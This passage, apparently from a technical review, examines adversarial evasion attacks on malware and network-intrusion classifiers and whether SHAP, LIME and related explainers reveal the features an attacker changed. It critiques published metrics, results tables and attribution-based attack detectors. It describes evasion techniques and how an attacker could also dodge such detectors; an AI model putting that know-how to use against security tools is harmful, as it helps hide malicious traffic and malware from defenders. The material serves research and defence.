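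Amich and Eshete count an altered input as highly correlated with its modifications if it evades the classifier and has a perturbation precision above 0.5, a threshold they chose based on their own observations. They also repeated the experiment with an attack that used explanations of the original inputs and modified only features that pointed towards the true class.

| Data | Model | Highly correlated | Perturbation error | Highly correlated, guided attack | Perturbation error, guided attack |
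|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace | Neural network | 34.6% | 33.0% | 92.0% | 14.2% |
| CuckooTrace | Logistic regression | 35.0% | 38.9% | 96.3% | 6.0% |
| CuckooTrace | Random forest | 36.1% | 60.7% | 48.5% | 51.3% |
| CuckooTrace | Decision tree | 66.9% | 37.9% | 98.8% | 3.4% |
| CuckooTrace | Extra trees | 33.4% | 54.6% | 48.1% | 1.2% |
| EMBER | LightGBM | 95.0% | 7.5% | 99.6% | 2.7% |
| EMBER | Neural network | 96.7% | 4.9% | 97.8% | 2.7% |
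| MNIST | Neural network | 44.3% | 49.4% | 64.5% | 43.4% |

For the original attack, an average of 55 percent of the altered inputs were highly correlated with their modifications, and 36 percent of the modifications pointed towards the true class. These averages describe none of the datasets well. Nearly all the inputs were highly correlated on EMBER, but only about a third were for most of the CuckooTrace models. Amich and Eshete conclude that an attack can have a high evasion rate even when many of its modifications are ineffective.

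The formula for the highly correlated share divides by all altered inputs, including those that failed to evade the classifier. But LightGBM still classified 56 percent of its altered inputs correctly, so at most 44 percent could have been both evasive and highly correlated. The reported 95 percent makes sense only as a share of the inputs that evaded it.

The guided attack is the best evidence that the explanations contained useful information. It lowered the accuracy of all eight models further than the original attack had, by an average of 13.4 percentage points. After it, four of the five CuckooTrace models misclassified every altered input. The improvement in the correlation measures is weaker evidence, because the same explainer was used both to choose the modifications and to evaluate them.

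### What these measures miss

Perturbation error depends on a feature's direction after the attack, but whether a modification helped the attacker depends on how its contribution changed.

| Contribution to "malicious" before | After | Effect of the change | How the measure counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Helped the attacker | Error |
| 1 | 3 | Hindered the attacker | Error |
| −1 | −3 | Helped the attacker | Success |
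| −3 | −1 | Hindered the attacker | Success |

The first row counts as an error because the feature still contributes to "malicious", even though the modification removed two-thirds of that contribution. The last row counts as a success because the feature contributes to "benign", even though it already did so before the modification, which weakened that contribution. The average of 36 percent is therefore the share of modified features that still pointed to the true class, which can differ from the share whose modification worked against the attacker.

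This objection is weaker for linear models on CuckooTrace, where a modification always changes a feature from 0 to 1. This changes the model's score by the feature's weight w. If the explainer measures contributions from the feature's average value p, the contribution after the attack is w(1 − p), which has the same sign as w, so its direction shows whether the modification helped. This need not hold for tree-based models, where features interact, or for EMBER and MNIST, whose features can take many values.

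Neutral features cause another problem because they lower the precision without raising the error. Suppose an attack modifies ten features, of which four point to "benign", one to "malicious" and five to neither. The precision is 0.4, so the input does not count as highly correlated, even though only one feature points to the wrong class. Something like this seems to have happened with the guided attack on the extra trees model, where the perturbation error was only 1.2 percent but fewer than half of the altered inputs were highly correlated.

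The measures also do not account for the size of each contribution. Amich and Eshete found files with high perturbation precision that the classifier still detected as malware. They suggest that a few modifications in the wrong direction can decide the outcome, or that the explanations were inaccurate. A file may also have started so far from the decision boundary that many small changes in the right direction were not enough.

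Perturbation precision considers only the modified features, so it cannot show whether the explainer would have led an analyst to them. For example, an attack could modify ten features that all point to "benign" while fifty unmodified features have larger attributions.

The results also depend on how reliable the explainers are. Amich and Eshete ran SHAP 100 times on the same MNIST image and found that the attributions differed by about 1 percent on average. This difference can change the sign of an attribution close to zero, which affects the measures because they are based on counting signs. They did not repeat this check for LIME, which they used for seven of the eight models. They warn that LIME's linear approximation may fit random forests and extra trees poorly, and that an attacker can manipulate explanations as well as predictions.

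Later results suggest that LIME's instability can be much worse. In their audit of network intrusion detection, El-Mahmoud and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on the same inputs and compared the sets of top features. They measured overlap as the number of features common to two sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.15 to 0.23 on NSL-KDD, depending on the classifier, and 1.0 on two other datasets.

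### Features that seem unimportant but help an attacker

An analyst who checks only the features on which the classifier generally relies can miss those an attack changed. Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a connection one packet at a time, to detect network attacks. It used 15 features, including port numbers, protocol, packet length and interarrival time (the delay since the previous packet). On the CIC-IDS-2017 dataset, it classified 99.7 percent of connections correctly.

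The simulated attacker could change only the packet length and the interarrival time, and could only increase them, because shorter packets would carry less information and shorter delays might be physically impossible. The attacker could change only the packets it sent, except in botnet traffic, where it controls both ends. Even so, the Carlini–Wagner attack got about 80 percent of the malicious connections past the detector at distances that the researchers considered acceptable.

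The importance of each feature was measured in two ways. Input perturbation replaces a feature's values with values drawn at random from the dataset and records the drop in accuracy. Feature dropout trains a separate network that can handle missing features, then records the drop in accuracy when one is missing.

| Feature | Accuracy drop, input perturbation | Accuracy drop, feature dropout |
|---|---|---|
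| Protocol | 0.207 | 0.001 |
| Packet length | 0.165 | 0.001 |
| Destination port | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| Interarrival time | 0.024 | 0 |

The two features the attacker changed, packet length and interarrival time, had almost no importance according to feature dropout. The result is less clear with input perturbation, which ranks packet length second of the 15 features and interarrival time tenth. The attack changed both features together, so its success does not show that changing interarrival time alone would have evaded the classifier.

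Hartl and colleagues prefer feature dropout for measuring importance because random replacement creates combinations of features absent from the training data. But a low dropout score can mean that other features contain the same information. For example, a network trained to work without packet length can use the port and TCP flags instead. The deployed network still takes packet length as an input, so an attacker can still cause a misclassification by changing it.

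Importance and usefulness to an attacker also differ because an attacker can choose atypical values. Suppose a detector labels any connection benign if a certain header field is 77, which occurs in 1 of every 1,000 malicious connections. Replacing the field with random values from the dataset would change the label of only about 0.2 percent of malicious connections, so the field looks unimportant. But an attacker who sets it to 77 will always evade the detector.

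Hartl and colleagues therefore propose a separate measure, feature sensitivity, for how far a feature can change the prediction. They calculate it as the mutual information between the feature X and the classifier's output Y:

I(X; Y) = average of log [ f(x, y) / (f(x) f(y)) ]

Here f(x, y) is the probability that a value and an output occur together, and f(x) and f(y) are their separate probabilities. The result is zero if the output is unrelated to the feature and grows as the feature determines more of the output. By this measure the protocol substantially influenced the prediction, even though the dropout network was almost as accurate without it.

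Mutual information still depends on how often each value occurs. If the value 77 occurs at its natural frequency of 0.1 percent, the mutual information in the example is only 0.011 bits. If the analyst uses 77 in half the tests, it rises to 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no output. To find such weaknesses, the analyst has to test the values an attacker could send, including rare ones.

As a defence, the researchers retrained the network without packet length and interarrival time. Accuracy on whole connections fell only from 99.7 to 99.3 percent, although errors more than doubled. The attack necessarily stopped working, because the simulated attacker could change only those two features.

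Researchers use "importance" and "sensitivity" differently. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) argues that perturbing a feature measures only the model's sensitivity to it, and that importance must also account for interactions between features, which the paper does with Shapley values. Hartl and colleagues instead treat input perturbation as mainly a measure of importance. Researchers should therefore report how they calculated a feature ranking, because both terms can refer to the same test.

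Important features can also be useful to attackers. In the experiment by Mangiacapre and colleagues, changing the packet field with the highest SHAP importance evaded the detector most reliably. However, a low importance score alone does not rule out a feature's use in an attack.

### Locating modified features in network records

The audit by El-Mahmoud and colleagues checks where the modified features appear in the explainer's ranking, which tests the analyst's problem more directly. It uses the intrusion datasets NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The researchers attacked a neural network with FGSM and PGD, first without restrictions and then with a repair step after the attack. The repair restores valid values, puts the minimum, mean and maximum back in order, sets TCP-only fields to zero for other protocols, and recalculates features defined by a formula.

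With changes of up to a tenth of each feature's range, the repair reduced FGSM's success rate from 63.7 to 51.5 percent and PGD's from 74.6 to 58.8 percent, so about four-fifths of the successes remained. By contrast, when Chernikova and Oprea repaired successful Carlini–Wagner examples, almost none still evaded the classifier. This is possibly because Carlini–Wagner looks for vectors just past the decision boundary, where a small correction can undo them, while FGSM and PGD usually go further. An attack that took the rules into account during its search might do better than these repaired ones, but the audit did not test any.

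The researchers compared ordinary LIME and SHAP with versions that account for network protocols. Their version of LIME chooses a protocol, draws categorical values from records with that protocol, adds noise to the numeric features and repairs the result before running the classifier. This is meant to avoid basing explanations on impossible records, a problem that also affects Shapley values. The results are averages over the four datasets.

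| Explainer | Top-1 overlap | Top-3 overlap | Mean rank of modified features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.064 | 0.200 | 73.0 |
| SHAP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 123.0 |
| Protocol-aware LIME | 0.152 | 0.384 | 41.2 |
| Protocol-aware SHAP | 0.038 | 0.122 | 87.5 |

The protocol-aware version of LIME more than doubled the top-1 overlap, but the feature it ranked first was still one the attack had not changed about 85 percent of the time. El-Mahmoud and colleagues describe the result as a useful cue for an investigation but not a basis for automatic responses. Their version changes how LIME samples records and also repairs them to follow the protocol's rules, so the improvement may not come from the repairs.

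These results are hard to compare with chance. FGSM modifies nearly every feature, so if the test counted all the modified features, even a random ranking would have a top-1 overlap close to 1. The test must have counted far fewer, and the scores depend on how the researchers chose them.

The mean ranks are also hard to judge because the paper does not report how many features each dataset had after encoding. In a separate experiment, the researchers used LIME to remove 59.1 percent of the features, leaving an average of 42.7, which suggests roughly 100 features per dataset. A random ranking would then have a mean rank of about 50, and only protocol-aware LIME would beat it. But SHAP's mean rank of 123 is impossible with 100 features, so the test of modified features may have used a different encoding or given more weight to the larger datasets.

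The audit also replaced the top-ranked features with their average values and measured how well the attributions predicted the change in the classifier's score. For the neural network, the average correlation was 0.28 for ordinary LIME and −0.07 for the protocol-aware version, even though the protocol-aware version was better at locating modified features. This test may be flawed, since replacing features with averages can create records that break the rules.

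Protocol-aware LIME was also poor at finding features that experts associate with particular network attacks. For each type of attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the researchers listed six to eight such features. On average, protocol-aware LIME's top 15 features included only 6.4 percent of them, while the best method for each of seven attack types found 40 to 63 percent. A feature can be typical of an attack without being one the attacker changed to evade detection, so an explainer can do well on one test and badly on the other.

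Repeatability cannot replace either test, because an explainer can return the same wrong features on every run. On UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, ordinary LIME returned the same top features every time, while the average overlap for the protocol-aware version was 0.575.

### A guarantee for classifiers that vote

All these results are averages over particular attacks, and an attacker who knows about the explainer can try to keep the modified features out of its top-ranked features. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) proves a lower bound on how many modified features an explanation must include, whatever the attacker does. The bound applies only to random subspace ensemble classifiers.

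Such an ensemble runs a base model many times on the same input. Each time, the base model sees a random subset of k features and the rest are masked. The label with the most votes wins. The importance of feature i for the winning label is

importance = (1 / N) × (share of the subsets containing i that vote for the label),

where N is the total number of features. The scores add up to the label's share of all votes. Wang and Jia prove that they rank the features in the same order as Shapley values for the ensemble's vote share. The calculation reuses votes that the ensemble has already collected, so it takes only a few hundredths of a second.

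The guarantee holds because modifying a feature affects only the subsets that contain it. Suppose a file has 100 features and the ensemble uses subsets of five. Before the attack, 95 percent of the subsets vote "malicious" and 5 percent vote "benign". To change the label, the attacker must switch at least 45 percent of the votes. Modifying 11 features isn't enough, since only 44.9 percent of subsets contain at least one of them. Modifying 12 affects 48.0 percent of subsets, and nearly all of those must vote "benign" for the attack to succeed. Most of the 12 modified features will then have importance scores close to the maximum.

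Only about 41 percent of the subsets containing an unmodified feature also contain one of the 12 modified features. If the original "benign" votes were spread evenly over the features, at most about 46 percent of the subsets containing an unmodified feature can vote "benign". The modified features therefore tend to rank higher. The bound is weaker if the original votes were close, if the subsets are large, or if a few unmodified features already produced most of the "benign" votes.

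The formal result gives the certified detection size, which is the largest number r such that, whenever modifying at most T features changes the label, at least r of the modified features are among the top e. Dividing r by T gives the certified detection rate. Because the researchers estimate the votes from a sample of subsets, the bound holds at a confidence level they set to 99 percent.

They tested this on images, treating each square patch as one feature and reporting the top 5 percent of patches. When the attacker could modify one patch, the average certified rate was between 86 and 96 percent, depending on the dataset. With five patches, it was between 63 and 84 percent. The rates were highest for ImageNette, where the explanation reports about 13 of an image's 256 patches. If five patches are modified, the report is guaranteed to include at least 84 percent of them on average, with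 the 1 percent chance of error, but most of the 13 reported patches are unmodified.

The ensembles processed only 5 percent of each image at a time. Without an attack, they correctly classified 94 percent of images in ImageNette but only 72 percent in CIFAR-10 and 70 percent in ImageNet-100. A security team would have to weigh these errors against the guarantee.

Wang and Jia also measured recall on film reviews in which an attacker had inserted a trigger word three times. This was a backdoor attack, which is a form of poisoning rather than evasion, but the task of finding the responsible words is the same. The five words their method ranked highest included 89.2 percent of the triggers, compared with 49.1 percent for Shapley values. Its precision was 0.535, and the maximum was 0.6 because only three of the five words could be triggers. The comparison favours the new method because, to save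 computing time, they calculated the Shapley values for the base model rather than for the ensemble whose decision they wanted to explain.

The experiments cover text and images. Feature dependence would make the guarantee harder to use on tabular security data, because T includes every feature that changes, directly or indirectly. In the original domain example, one action changes four of five features, so a limit of one or two modified features would not cover it. A possible solution is to mask each feature family as a unit and count it as one feature, much as the image experiments treat a patch of pixels.

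The certified detection size also depends on the votes for the original input x. Developers can calculate it for test data before they deploy the classifier. An analyst who has only x′ can still use the ranking, but cannot calculate how many of the modified features the ranking is certain to include.

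## Attribution drift: how the model's explanation differs before and after an attack

Researchers who simulate an attack have both x and x′, so they can run the explainer on each vector and compare the results. With A_j(x) for the attribution of feature j, its attribution drift is

Δ_j = A_j(x′) − A_j(x).

SHAP attributions sum to the classifier's output minus a fixed baseline, so the drifts of all the features sum to f(x′) − f(x), the change in the output.

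In a linear classifier, only the attributions of modified features drift if the explainer treats features as independent. Each drift equals the effect of that feature's change on the score, such as −0.8 for connections per host in the original domain example. When features interact, the attribution of an unmodified feature can drift too.

### Drift in features that nobody changed

Suppose a different domain classifier adds up points and labels a domain malicious if it has at least 2:

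- +0.3 if the domain is less than 30 days old
- +0.8 if it has more than 15 connections per host
- −0.4 if its HTML share is below 0.3, which is typical of software-update servers
- +2.0 if it is both less than 30 days old and below 0.3 in HTML share

A new domain with 20 connections per host and an HTML share of 0.10 gets 2.7 points. The attacker makes some of the existing connections return HTML, which raises the share to 0.50 and changes nothing else. The total falls to 1.1, and the domain is classified as benign. The table gives Shapley values relative to a reference domain that meets none of the conditions.

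| Feature | Modified? | Attribution before | Attribution after | Drift | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration age | No | 1.3 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Connections per host | No | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| HTML share | Yes | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 3 | 3 |

Registration age has the largest drift, although the attacker didn't change it. Before the attack, it split the 2 points for the combination equally with the HTML share, and both features lost their half when the HTML share rose. The HTML share, the only feature the attacker changed, ranks third both before and after the attack. Connections per host moves to first place even though neither its value nor its attribution changed. Shapley values with x as the baseline would instead attribute the whole change of −1.6 to the HTML share.

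A modified feature can also have no drift. If the attacker had doubled the bytes as well, this classifier would have ignored the change. Conditional Shapley values behave differently, because they can credit a feature that the model ignores. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, work out the case of a detector g(B) that uses feature B and ignores a related feature R. For a file with R = r, the attribution of R is

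½ × (average of g(B) among files with R = r − overall average of g(B)).

If an attacker changes only R, the detector's output stays the same, but R's attribution can move. B's attribution then moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, because the two must add up to the same total. Mohseni and colleagues also prove that R's attribution can change sign when the dataset changes. Explanations of x and x′ therefore need the same background data, or some of the drift will come from the explainer.

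### Measures of drift

Studies usually reduce the two lists of attributions to one number. The table shows four common measures and their values in the example, where m is the number of features.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 − 6 × Σ (change in rank)² / (m(m² − 1)) | 0.5 |
| Overlap of the top features | Features in both lists / features in either list | 0 for the top 1, 1 for the top 2 |
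| Cosine similarity | Σ A_j(x) A_j(x′) / (length of A(x) × length of A(x′)) | 0.74 |
| Euclidean distance | √(Σ Δ_j²) | 1.17 |

These measures respond to different changes. If an attack halved every attribution, the Euclidean distance would show drift, but the ranks, the overlap and the cosine similarity would stay the same. However, the distance depends on the unit of the classifier's output, so a distance in probabilities is not comparable with one in log-odds. Rank correlation gives swaps at the bottom of a long list as much weight as swaps at the top, even though the attributions at the bottom may be almost equal.

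*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) found such disagreements when it altered network records by increasing amounts. Cosine similarity declined only moderately, even as the top features and the sizes of the attributions changed. For one model, the median overlap of the top five features was 0.667 at every level of alteration, although the mean fell. The overlap of two lists of five can take only six values. Sharing four features gives 4/6, or 0.667, and sharing three gives 3/7, or 0.429, so the median can easily stay the same while the explanations get worse.

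### Windows malware that evades a second model

Imran, Appice and Malerba (2024) compared explanations before and after realistic attacks in an early study, *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models*. They collected 13,541 malicious and 13,494 benign Windows programs and tested two existing detectors. MalConv is a neural network that reads the first megabyte of a file as raw bytes. LGBM combines many decision trees and uses 2,381 engineered features, such as byte counts, imported functions and properties of the file's sections. Without an attack, MalConv missed 38 percent of the malware and LGBM missed 13 percent.

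Five attacks altered files to evade MalConv, and the files that succeeded were then given to LGBM. Each attack edits the program itself, in places that do not affect how it runs. Three of them make their edits in or near the DOS header, a block at the start of the file kept mainly for compatibility with an older operating system.

| Attack | What it alters | Evasions of MalConv | Net evasions of LGBM | Changes in LGBM's top 20 features |
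|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | Adds sections copied from benign programs | 6,857 | 1,266 | Many |
| Extend | Enlarges the DOS header and fills the new space | 7,951 | 306 | Many |
| Shift | Inserts bytes before the first section | 3,423 | 41 | Many |
| Full DOS | Overwrites bytes in the DOS header | 6,115 | −10 | None |
| FGSM padding + slack | Fills gaps between sections and adds bytes at the end | 4,384 | −157 | Few |

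Net evasions are the number of malicious files LGBM detected before the attack minus the number it detected afterwards. A negative figure means the alterations caused more new detections than evasions. A net figure cannot establish the paper's conclusion that Full DOS and FGSM produced no file that evaded both models, because a larger number of new detections could offset a few evasions.

Imran and colleagues also measured how much each attack changed the files, in raw bytes and in LGBM's features. They scaled every dimension to run from 0 to 1, took the Euclidean distance and divided it by the number of dimensions. These distances can be compared between attacks within the same space, but not between the two spaces, because the Euclidean distance grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions. For example, a change of 0.1 in every dimension gives about 0.0001 for a million bytes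 and 0.002 for 2,381 features.

Full DOS and FGSM stayed closest to the original bytes. GAMMA generally moved files furthest in both byte space and feature space, and it also transferred best to LGBM. The GAMMA files that evaded LGBM had generally moved further in LGBM's feature space than those that did not. The researchers conclude that an attack on the bytes must markedly change the engineered features to evade a model like LGBM.

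This correlation covers five attacks, so even if distance and success were unrelated, the attack that moved files furthest would have a one-in-five chance of being the most successful. GAMMA also copies material from benign programs, while the other four attacks calculate bytes to fool MalConv. The benign material could explain both the distance and the evasions. The comparison within GAMMA avoids this problem, but the files differ. For instance, adding a section changes the byte counts of a small program more than those of a large one, and small programs may be easier to disguise for other reasons. Byte distances can also overstate the change. Inserting bytes near the start of a file shifts everything after them, so most positions can hold a different byte even though the attack left the rest of the program almost unchanged.

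The researchers averaged each feature's SHAP attribution towards "malware" over the original files and over their altered versions, then ranked the top 20 features for each set. With GAMMA, many features entered the list or changed places. The paper suggests that these changes highlight the features through which the attack mainly fooled LGBM, but the rankings alone do not support this, because a feature can change places without having any part in the attack, as the registration age example shows. The paper also marks the features whose values had changed, which is more direct evidence of what the attack altered.

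It is also unclear how many of the files in the comparison had evaded LGBM. The text says they all did, but it counts 6,857 of them, which is the number that evaded MalConv. If the averages cover all 6,857 files, they mostly describe files that LGBM still detected. Shift is another reason for caution, because it changed many places in the ranking but had a net evasion rate of only about 1 percent.

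### Attributions that move while labels stay the same

Later work distinguishes drift from evasion more clearly. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), the cosine similarity between attributions for original and altered inputs fell under FGSM and further under PGD. The features a model appeared to rely on could change substantially even when its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks one class above the other, changed by only a few percentage points.

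In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) measured both robustness and attribution drift on four security datasets. One covers phishing pages, two cover network traffic (UNSW-NB15 and NF-ToN-IoT), and one covers encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021). They attacked a neural network with FGSM and PGD. They attacked two models built from decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost, with ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump, which need only the model's answers to queries. The attacks could change each feature by at most 0.30 standard deviations.

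Their Robustness Index is the classifier's average accuracy as the attack's limit ε rises from zero to its maximum. For drift, they take the mean absolute change in SHAP value for each feature, as in their earlier *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), and average it over the features to get D(ε). The Explainability Stability Index (ESI) is then

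ESI = 1 − average of D(ε) / D(ε_max),

where the average runs over the same limits. A value near 0 means that most of the drift has already happened at small limits. The published values for the tree models come from ZOO's altered inputs.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | Robustness, ZOO | Robustness, Square Attack | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.287 |
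| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.142 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.214 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.140 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 |

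ZOO barely lowered XGBoost's accuracy on three of the four datasets. It estimates the gradient by changing each feature slightly and comparing the outputs, but XGBoost's output changes in steps, so most small changes have no effect and the direction of the attack is close to random. Giving ZOO more queries did not help on the phishing data. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that increase the error, showed that XGBoost was far from robust. ZOO's failed alterations still changed XGBoost's attributions. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that an attack too weak to fool a classifier can still mislead an analyst who reads its explanations.

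The table supports only part of this conclusion, because the ESI measures when drift happens, not how large it is. Multiplying every drift by 1,000 would leave the ESI unchanged. With the ten limits in the study, the lowest possible value is 1/18, or 0.056, unless drift falls again as the limit rises. XGBoost's score on HIKARI-2021 therefore suggests that drift reached its full size at the first limit above zero, 0.033 standard deviations, and then levelled off. The score does not show whether that drift would be large enough to change an analyst's conclusion.

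The ESI also does not rank the two tree models reliably. With ZOO, the random forest scored higher than XGBoost on all four datasets. With Square Attack, it scored higher on two, and the models were level on NF-ToN-IoT. On HIKARI-2021, XGBoost scored higher because its drift grew more gradually, even though its average drift was about ten times the random forest's. That ratio is hard to interpret because the study calculates XGBoost's attributions in log-odds and the random forest's in probabilities. Across five repetitions of the ZOO comparison with different random seeds, the random forest scored higher every time on UNSW-NB15 but only three times on NF-ToN-IoT.

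On the phishing data, ZOO left XGBoost's average accuracy at 0.980 and Square Attack cut it to 0.362, but the ESI was almost the same (0.111 and 0.117). Attributions changed similarly whether the attack mostly failed or mostly succeeded. Drift in a successful attack is therefore weak evidence about why it succeeded, unless the analyst also measures drift in failed attempts and under random noise of the same size. Patel's experiment with rounded ages supports this, since many attributions changed while the predicted class did not.

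All five attacks change each feature independently, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the resulting network records could not exist. Some of the measured drift may come from these impossible records.

### SHAP fingerprints

A detector in use receives only x′, so it cannot calculate drift without an explanation from before the attack. It can instead learn what attributions normally look like and flag those that look different. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, did this for images. They trained a second network to tell normal images from attacked ones using SHAP values for the first network's internal layers.

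Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, adapted the idea to network traffic and removed the need for attacked examples in training. Their data came from a test network of 105 connected devices, and a neural network classified the traffic as benign or malicious from 39 features. The detector works in four steps:

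1. Calculate the SHAP values of the incoming record, which the paper calls its fingerprint.
2. Pass them through an autoencoder trained on the fingerprints of unaltered malicious traffic.
3. Measure the squared distance between the original fingerprint and the autoencoder's reconstruction.
4. Flag the record if this error exceeds 0.02, a threshold that 99 percent of unaltered validation records stayed below.

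The researchers tested it on 10,000 unaltered records and 10,000 altered ones for each of three attacks. For comparison, they also tested an adversarially trained detector with the same structure.

| Error | SHAP fingerprints | Adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on unaltered records | 45 (0.45%) | 265 (2.65%) |
| Missed FGSM records | 52 (0.52%) | 1,023 (10.23%) |
| Missed PGD records | 0 | 790 (7.90%) |
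| Missed DeepFool records | 96 (0.96%) | 3,351 (33.51%) |

These error rates are low, but the detector can still raise many false alarms on a busy network. If 100 of a million records a day were altered, it would catch about 99 of them and raise around 4,500 false alarms.

The choice of training data also makes it unclear what the detector recognises. A successful attack on malicious traffic changes the classifier's output to benign, and the SHAP values change too because they have to add up to the new output minus the baseline. An autoencoder trained only on the fingerprints of malicious traffic might flag the altered record simply because the classifier now labels it benign. If so, it would also flag genuinely benign traffic. Sharma and colleagues do not give a separate false alarm rate for benign traffic, which would settle the question.

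An alarm does not show which features were modified either. The researchers had the original records, so they could compare feature rankings before and after the attacks. Under FGSM, the time between packets rose from 33rd place to 2nd, while a feature called "Number" stayed first. They describe "Number" as robust to manipulation, but FGSM moves nearly every feature by the same amount, so the shifts in rank cannot show which of the two the attack altered more. The published rankings also need checking, because the FGSM and DeepFool columns are identical for all 39 features, which is very unlikely for two different attacks.

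### Drift without an attack

Attributions also drift when the data change for ordinary reasons. *LAMDA* (2025) compares the 100 features with the largest SHAP values in consecutive months, using a collection of Android apps from 2013 to 2025. The Jaccard distance between the lists was usually close to 0.9, which means they shared only about 18 features, even though the researchers had not simulated any evasion attack. Part of this turnover may be sampling error, since they computed SHAP values for only 100 apps per month. Comparing two samples from the same month would show how much. On an older Android dataset, the lists were more stable and the distance fell over time.

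*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses this sensitivity to detect shifts in ordinary data, and reports that tracking attributions detects input shifts better than the best alternatives it tested. Such a method will raise false alarms if its users treat every shift as an attack.

Retraining the classifier can have the same effect. When Imran and colleagues trained a new LGBM model on their own data, it missed 75 of GAMMA's 6,857 files. Adding GAMMA files to the training data reduced this to 2. The files whose classifications were corrected had not changed, but their SHAP rankings had, and for one byte feature, the values that indicated malware switched from high to low. Mohseni and colleagues found a similar effect after adding exact copies of a Windows malware detector's features. The attributions of 20 original features fell by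 49.5 percent, although the detector performed as well as before.

One reply is to measure ordinary drift first and treat only the excess as suspicious. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) calculates the expected drift Δ by applying small changes that are not attacks, such as noise or gradual shifts in the data. Its reliability index is 1 / (1 + Δ), so an explanation that never changes scores 1. An analyst could compare an attack's drift with this expected drift for the same model. For detectors in use, Sharma and colleagues suggest continual learning as future work. This would let the autoencoder adapt to changes in normal traffic, but it might also learn to accept attacks that become common. They do not report testing their detector on traffic from a later period or another network.

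### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it as well. The 2023 survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* covers a range of attacks on explanations, including altered inputs and poisoned training data, along with defences against them. To evade a fingerprint detector, an attacker could search for the altered record that minimises

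evasion loss + λ × reconstruction error,

where the evasion loss is low when the classifier gives the wrong label and λ sets the importance of keeping the fingerprint normal. Sharma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, but their three attacks ignore the autoencoder. The second goal might force the attacker to make larger changes or fail more often. Without a test of such an attack, the low error rates apply only to attackers who do not know about the detector or do not try to avoid it.

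Attacks Meet Interpretability, a 2018 detector for face recognition, strengthens the neurons that respond to features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others and raises an alarm if the predicted person changes. A 2019 critique reported that the Carlini–Wagner attack could evade it. Ma and Ye (2025) re-examined the original results and the critique in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. With the default settings, the detector caught 19 to 66 percent of altered images, depending on the attack, compared with 85 to 98 percent in the original paper. They could match the original figures only by tuning one setting separately for each attack, which a defender who does not know the attack in advance cannot do.

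Ma and Ye also partly reply to the critique, reporting that three Carlini–Wagner images that evaded the detector at its default setting no longer did so after tuning. But the tuned detector also flagged 92 percent of the images that had not fooled the classifier (4,948 of 5,385). The original evaluation could not have revealed this problem, because its test set contained only adversarial images.
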